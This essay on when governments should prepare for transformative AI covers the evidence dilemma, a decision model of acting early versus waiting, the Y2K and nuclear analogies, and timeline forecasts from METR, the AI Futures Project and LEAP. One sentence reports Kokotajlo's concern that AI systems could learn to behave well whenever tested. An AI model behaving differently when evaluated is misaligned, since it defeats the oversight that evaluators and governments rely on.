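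Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He wanted governance that could adapt to new evidence. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a similar, common approach of keeping the technology itself flexible so that people can correct mistakes when they find them. A hospital could, for instance, avoid relying on a single company's model and keep staff who can work without it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests that governments could also try to predict early how people would live with a technology under different rules, though this would again face the problems with forecasting.

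Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act on limited evidence, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The most capable systems improve noticeably from month to month, so companies may replace a model before researchers understand it, while major laws usually take years.

Waiting will not necessarily produce the missing evidence. Companies hold much of it and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Some harms also appear only once people use a system. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

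### Whether ignorance is a reason to wait

In September 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 colleagues published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*. They said that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of those risks could do more harm than good. Calls for evidence-based policy had suddenly multiplied by then, and Transformer's *What would evidence based AI policy* noted that these calls implied California's SB 1047 was not based on evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

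*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that the evidence is biased and that waiting will not correct it. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there are no data on disasters that have not yet happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times before exploding on its tenth launch. Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

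Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had business ties that it did not disclose. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the statement's proposed standard was wrong. Their reply is more useful where it separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do (as a ban on a food ingredient does), from process regulation, which governs how they do it (as a rule about nutrition labels does). They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because that would reduce the ignorance.

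They propose 15 measures for producing evidence, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They argue that without such requirements, companies have a reason not to record dangers. Lawyers commonly advise businesses against writing down safety concerns because opponents could use the documents in court.

Opponents may answer that the requirements would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They add that if stricter rules did follow, it would be because the new information had persuaded lawmakers. The second reply is convincing, but the first doesn't help a small company that has made no such promises, so the thresholds for these rules still matter. But a badly drawn threshold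 does less harm in a registration rule, where it usually results in some unnecessary paperwork, than in a ban, where it can stop a useful product.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In a July 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and 19 coauthors acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited uncertainty. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect independent researchers (Stanford HAI, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, also calls for more transparency and reporting from leading developers. Ball and Kokotajlo, who disagree about a great deal, had jointly proposed transparency rules in TIME in October 2024. The remaining dispute is mostly about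 how much evidence should come before a licence requirement or a ban.

### A simple model of when to wait

A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers rather than estimates, can show what that dispute depends on. Suppose transformative AI arrives with probability *p*, and a protective measure that costs *C* would prevent a loss of *S* if it does. A government that waits can still act in time if it gets a usable warning, which happens with probability *w* when the technology does arrive.

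Acting now is worth *pS − C* on average, since the government pays whether or not AI arrives. Waiting is worth *pw(S − C)*, since the government pays only if a warning comes. Acting now is therefore better when

$$p(1-w)S > C(1-pw)$$

With *p* = 0.2, *S* = 5 and *C* = 0.5, a 50% chance of a usable warning makes the left side 0.50 and the right side 0.45, so the government should act now. If the chance of a warning is 70% and the forecast of AI is unchanged, the figures are 0.30 and 0.43, so the government should wait.

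The table shows how probable transformative AI has to be before acting now is the better choice, with *S* still at 5.

| Chance of a usable warning | Cheap measure (*C* = 0.05) | Moderate measure (*C* = 0.5) | Expensive measure (*C* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 57% |
| 70% | 3% | 27% | 69% |
| 90% | 9% | 53% | 87% |

A cheap measure is worth taking early even if transformative AI is unlikely to arrive and a warning is likely to come first. For expensive measures, people who disagree only about the likelihood of a warning can reach opposite conclusions about whether to act early.

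A warning is usable only if it comes early enough for the measure to work. If the first unmistakable sign appears a year before the danger, governments have plenty of time to impose a reporting rule that lawyers have already drafted, but not to train several hundred inspectors. Governments can therefore raise *w* by shortening their own lead times, even if they learn nothing new about AI. People who favour waiting have good reason to support this, because it makes waiting safer.

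Experts disagree widely about whether a clear warning will come. The philosopher Toby Ord expects that if progress is gradual, existing systems will make the danger plain, so people won't have to extrapolate to see it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also describes a less reassuring case, in which AI begins to improve itself and progress accelerates sharply. Kokotajlo fears that AI systems will learn to behave well whenever someone tests them, which is another reason to set *w* low. A warning also has to persuade people, and a government that has ignored several warnings may ignore the next.

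The model's most serious omission is harm done by the measure itself. In the example with an even chance of warning, acting now is worth only 0.05 more than waiting. Waiting would be better if a rule that came too early did more than 0.05 of damage, perhaps by driving research into secret military programmes. Waiting would also be better if the early rule prevented a loss of 4 instead of 5 because its drafters knew too little, since acting now would then be worth 0.30 and waiting 0.45.

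The model also leaves out false warnings, the reactions of rival countries, and any effect of the measure on when AI arrives. It therefore fits a slowdown badly, because a slowdown is meant to delay AI. It also doesn't specify how to value extinction. If *S* is large enough, almost any measure passes, however small *p* is. Sarma and colleagues object to arguments for preparation for this reason, since they think an appeal to catastrophic risk, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

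### Y2K and nuclear power

People in this debate often cite two earlier technologies, one to show that successful preparation looks like over-reaction and the other to show what society can lose through heavy regulation.

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion on the problem. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. But very little would also have gone wrong if the repairs had prevented a disaster.

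The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending on the Y2K bug was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. Defenders of the effort reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made elsewhere. Some of the faults were certainly real. A date error caused a hospital laboratory in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The comparison between countries suggests that some of the money was wasted, but it doesn't show how much.

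It could be even harder to judge whether precautions were needed for AI than for Y2K. If a safeguard prevented a global catastrophe, there would be no unprotected world for comparison. Y2K was also much easier to prepare for, because engineers knew the fault and the deadline, and could set a computer's clock forward to see what would happen.

Nuclear power is a warning that safety rules can do harm. In the 1970s American regulators kept adding requirements, sometimes while a plant was already under construction, and builders had to redo finished work. Costs rose steeply, and utilities went on burning coal, whose smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents do. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that the nuclear plants that were built had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. On this view, the added rules probably led to many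 deaths by prolonging the use of coal.

Regulation's share of the blame is uncertain. American reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. South Korea later built reactors at falling cost by repeating standard designs under stable rules. Its experience points to a problem with the flexible regulation often recommended for AI. Rules that change with the evidence may fit the technology better, but companies find it hard to plan around them.

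Nuclear power may also differ from AI in how bad an accident could be. Chernobyl was terrible, but it did not threaten humanity. If the worst AI accident would be about as bad, the nuclear comparison is a strong argument against heavy regulation. If it could be far worse, as MIRI believes, regulation that was excessive for reactors might be reasonable for AI.

### Which measures to take first

Governments would do better to judge each early measure by its cost and reversibility than to settle on a single answer about whether to act early. The table lists measures roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

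| Measure | Cost if the danger never comes | How easily governments can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity and reporting | Salaries and paperwork | Easily |
| If-then commitments | Little until a trigger is reached | Easily, and perhaps too easily if they are voluntary |
| Licensing | Slower products and fewer new competitors | With difficulty, once an agency and its licence holders depend on it |
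| Pause | Delayed benefits and possibly a lost lead | Easily on paper, though AI may leap ahead afterwards |
| Prohibition | Everything that superintelligence would have brought | With great difficulty, if it rests on a treaty |

Sarma and colleagues give priority to investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, including technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their progress and forums for international coordination. They argue that the timing of other measures should depend on the policy area. Labour policy can mostly wait for observed effects, but security rules should respond to AI capabilities before anyone deploys them, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research, talent and infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and restarting it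 is expensive.

They also want officials to say openly which measures depend on a particular timeline, so that someone reviews them when the evidence changes. They warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time, which they take as a reason to begin immediately with whatever governments can do fastest.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if an AI system reaches a stated capability. It is similar to the automatic rules that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments be able to verify and enforce companies' promises.

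Companies have already acted on this kind of reasoning. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. But most such commitments are still voluntary, and a company under pressure from competitors has a motive to reinterpret the conditions that trigger its safeguards.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers for a different reason. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and none of them alone changed policy much. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people will argue about what they mean when AI crosses them. They would use indicators to guide regular reviews, without committing governments to an automatic response. That avoids a foolish reaction to a badly chosen test, but it also lets officials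 keep postponing a decision. A compromise would be to make a review automatic and leave the response open, or to make only inexpensive responses automatic.

Licensing needs more evidence, because it gives officials the power to keep a product off the market and gives existing companies a reason to defend the system. Bostrom thinks that allowing AI only when it meets safety standards might in theory be better than banning it outright, but that sensible standards would be hard to write. Work on evaluation has to come first, because an agency that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one has no good basis for granting a licence.

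Some pauses are much riskier than others. Bostrom is most favourable to one in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. A company three months ahead can stop for up to three months without falling behind, and the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But leads are short, so such a pause might not be long enough. A government could impose a longer one, but there would be more risk that politics would decide when it ended. Bostrom also suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

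Supporters of prohibition also argue that a ban keeps other options open, because a country can lift a ban but it may be impossible to switch off a superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that those options would stay open. He compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. If the people in charge of a ban were always healthy enough to wait a few more decades, they might extend it indefinitely without ever deciding to. An expiry date would force them to decide, but it would also give a country that wanted to build superintelligence a date to prepare for.

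## How soon: what the forecasts say and how they are made

How long a government can safely wait to prepare depends partly on when transformative AI will arrive. In November 2026, a group of well-known forecasters wrote that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large panel had predicted AGI around 2050. Forecasters produce such dates by extending a measured trend, modeling how AI speeds up its own development, surveying experts, or pooling many people's predictions on a forecasting website.

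### Extending the trend in task length

The best-known trend comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR pays specialists to do a task and uses the time they need as a measure of its difficulty. AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, although it usually works several times faster.

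GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time at tasks that take people that long. Its results varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do an employee's daily work. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The specialists also start without knowing the project, as a new hire would, and a colleague who already knew the code could be much quicker.

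By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too short to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

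To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster must decide how long a horizon AI needs before it can do a job unaided. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo thought this would require a horizon of one year at 80% reliability, down from his earlier three years, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

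The longest 80% horizon that April was about 1.5 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double a little over ten times to reach it. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, that would take about three and a half years, until late 2029. Keeping the three-year requirement would have added only about six months. His median was mid-2028, which would require the doublings to speed up. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much they will speed up, and the AI Futures Project admits that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder.

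The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would move a forecast by only about four months.

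*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and finds a different problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with fairly little progress, but another tenfold increase, to five hours, takes much more. So fast doublings of short horizons are weak evidence of how fast longer ones will double.

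A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but only a third to a half as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger shortfall by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's data about their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

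If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lagged by five doublings, or about 18 months. The gap would weaken the forecasts much more if it kept growing. Naam thinks it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Redwood found a smaller gap and thinks it is not growing quickly. A few months of data from one company cannot settle whether the gap is growing.

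METR's November results give Naam some support. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing tests is part of AI research, so anyone who uses the trend to forecast automated research must also assume that this weakness will disappear.

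### From faster coding to a date

In August the AI Futures Project stopped relying mainly on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They were less uncertain about how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring than about how long a time horizon it would need.

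An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so their simplest model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Let *u* be today's uplift, *U* the uplift an Automated Coder would bring, and *d* the doubling time in months. The wait in months is then

$$d\times\log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

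| Inputs | *u* | *d* | *U* | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 3.5 | 20 | 9 months | Spring 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| Same, with a higher requirement | 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 months | Autumn 2028 |
| Top of the range METR measured | 1.2 | 5 | 20 | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| Bottom of the range METR measured | 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

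Estimates of present uplift range from 4% extra speed to 300%, but the forecast dates are only three years apart. The doubling time affects the dates more directly. If the extra speed doubled every ten months instead of every five, Kokotajlo's wait would grow from 21 months to 42.

Most of the evidence for a short doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. The extra speed therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this estimate to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers.

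Employees at an AI company may well exaggerate how much its product helps them. The AI Futures Project answers that a constant exaggeration, such as everyone reporting twice the true extra speed, would leave the doubling time unchanged. But some of the twelvefold increase could come from differences between the two surveys. The earlier figure is the median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean.

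People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up, because they cannot see how long the same work would have taken without it. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in May 2026 and concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR's later measurements put uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, so the true figure is probably higher.

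Lifland and colleagues also made forecasts from time horizons and from the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede that they may have favoured inputs that fit their existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before settling his inputs. The revenue method also requires guessing how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

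Two of the forecasters adjusted the model's results to allow for possible errors. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later, as he had done with an earlier model, to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of good training data at AI companies.

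All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, so a successful slowdown would not show that they were wrong. The forecasters chose this condition because they thought it more informative than guessing at future politics. Anyone using the forecasts to predict what will actually happen has to adjust them for the chance of a slowdown. If there is a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by spring 2028 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date, the overall chance by spring 2028 is 35%.

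An Automated Coder would still be well short of AGI. Coding is only part of AI research, which also involves choosing what to investigate and interpreting the results. If coding takes up 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the other 60% takes as long as before, so the team finishes its projects only about 1.6 times as fast. The AI Futures Project uses "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its August forecasting model predicts somewhat slower progress from Automated Coder to TED-AI than the earlier version did, because a company that discovers a better training method has to train a new AI model before it benefits.

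### The November revision

Within three months these forecasts were out of date. The main reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR's staff wrote after working inside the company for eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence it cited publicly was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

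In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Their August model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the earliest dates.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast to speed up AI progress by even a factor of 1.7 or 2. Progress in AI comes from computing power and better algorithms. If each had contributed half and computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the results takes nine times the labour.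 Cotra puts the requirement at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because researchers moving this fast use up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's answer. This is only mild support for that answer, because Cotra says a much higher or lower figure is plausible, and staff reports have the weaknesses that METR described in May.

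After reading METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues forecast a milestone beyond the Automated Coder. They call it the Superhuman AI Researcher, and it arrives when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

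| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
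| The August model, keeping only simulations that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Several of these six forecasts use data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed. The forecasters keep only the simulations that fit the new evidence, which are those where an unusual combination of inputs happened to produce a large effect. If the model misrepresents how AI speeds up research, those simulations will misrepresent it too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

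The revision also depends heavily on which version of METR's estimate is right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI is responsible for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, its effect is a factor of about 1.3. That would make November's news close to what Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

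Outsiders cannot easily choose between these readings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The most influential forecast of late 2026 thus rests largely on a judgment that few people can check. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

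### Asking experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

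- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The survey asked respondents indirectly when such a system would exist. They gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

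Those years assume that agreement comes before 2100. Multiplying by 80% to account for this puts the experts' overall chance of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. These figures are approximate because medians from a group do not multiply exactly.

Asking about the panel's future opinion lets the question resolve clearly without a referee to decide whether a system counts as AGI. But forecasters have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. After AI had taken over most occupations, panellists might still argue for years about a few that were hard to automate.

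LEAP earlier asked forecasters what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Critics objected that readers would mistake the answers for probabilities. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 30% chance that everyone will. For the AGI question, forecasters instead give the probability of a majority, which avoids this confusion, but the delay in reaching agreement remains.

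LEAP's experts also forecast AI's effect on society, using a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. This outcome is closer to the usual meaning of transformative AI than the one in the AGI question, and the experts thought it more likely by 2040. Many may expect AI to transform society before it can do every desk job. For a government deciding whether to prepare, a 35% chance by 2040 is more relevant than a median of 2050.

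Prediction platforms accept forecasts from anyone instead of using a fixed panel. On Metaculus, one of the best known, users enter probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each user once the answer is known. Its stricter AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions and do very well on two benchmarks. None of these tests requires AI to do a job, so the resulting date is not directly comparable with LEAP's.

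Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main forecasting methods in early 2026 and found that forecasts from all of them had moved earlier. On Metaculus, the forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even under definitions that include robotics. Prediction markets centred on the 2030s, as did models that project when developers will have enough computing power to train AGI. In the large survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for machines that can do every task was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, and the median forecast for the automation of every occupation was 48 years earlier.

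Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between independent methods strengthens the case for shorter timelines. The methods may be less independent than they look, since survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all see the same new AI systems and many of the same charts. None of the methods has a track record of resolved AGI forecasts, so nobody can tell how well calibrated they are. The shift toward shorter timelines is still a reason to doubt that AGI will come late, because forecasters who keep revising in one direction have probably been giving too little weight to the evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had underestimated the pace of progress.

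### Why informed forecasts are two decades apart

| Forecast | Milestone | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Simple uplift model with Kokotajlo's inputs, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Development as fast as is feasible | Spring 2028 |
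| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Definitions explain part of the difference. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to replace researchers at one company, while LEAP's AGI has to beat strong professionals at every desk job and be sold under a price cap. But TED-AI would come close to satisfying LEAP's definition. A company might keep it secret for a while or find it too expensive to sell, but neither would plausibly explain a 20-year gap. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

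Different assumptions widen the gap. Lifland and colleagues leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, while LEAP's panellists were free to allow for regulation, war or a collapse in investment. A panellist could agree with the AI Futures Project about the technology and still give a later date because she expected governments to intervene.

Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about recursive self-improvement. If it happens, the gap between automated research and TED-AI could be months. If experiments, computing power or good judgment hold research back, the hardest tasks could take decades to automate. LEAP's other answers suggest that most experts expected progress to slow. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. At one doubling every four months, it would have reached eight hours in early 2027, but the median expert expected that in 2030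 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it, and those with contacts inside AI companies hear about unreleased models. Surveying a broad panel reduces the influence of these specialists' enthusiasm, but also of their knowledge. LEAP's eighth wave closed in May, almost six months before METR published the assessment that changed many forecasters' minds, so its medians cannot reflect that evidence.

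Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Models now complete one-week tasks about half the time, and if METR's trend continued, they would complete three-week tasks at that rate by around May 2027. Success on METR's well-specified tasks would be weaker evidence than success on a real project, where someone first has to work out what the customer wants.

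## How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2030 or 2050, but many shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Their record on AI's social effects is mixed. For most of the field's history, people who predicted when human-level AI would arrive chose dates that were too early.

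### Tests that AI passed early

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 expected the best AI model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva scored about 50% that month. Experts had expected even less progress than the forecasters did. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, concluded that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" AI, and moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to 2050. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes this change in a long record of his and Kokotajlo's forecasts.

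A larger test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. They finished on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved so far. Four were about AI benchmarks, and the participants had given low probabilities to what then happened:

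| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General caution about new technology doesn't explain these errors, because forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. One plausible reason for the difference is that capturing carbon requires building a plant, whereas a benchmark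 score rises as soon as a company trains a better model.

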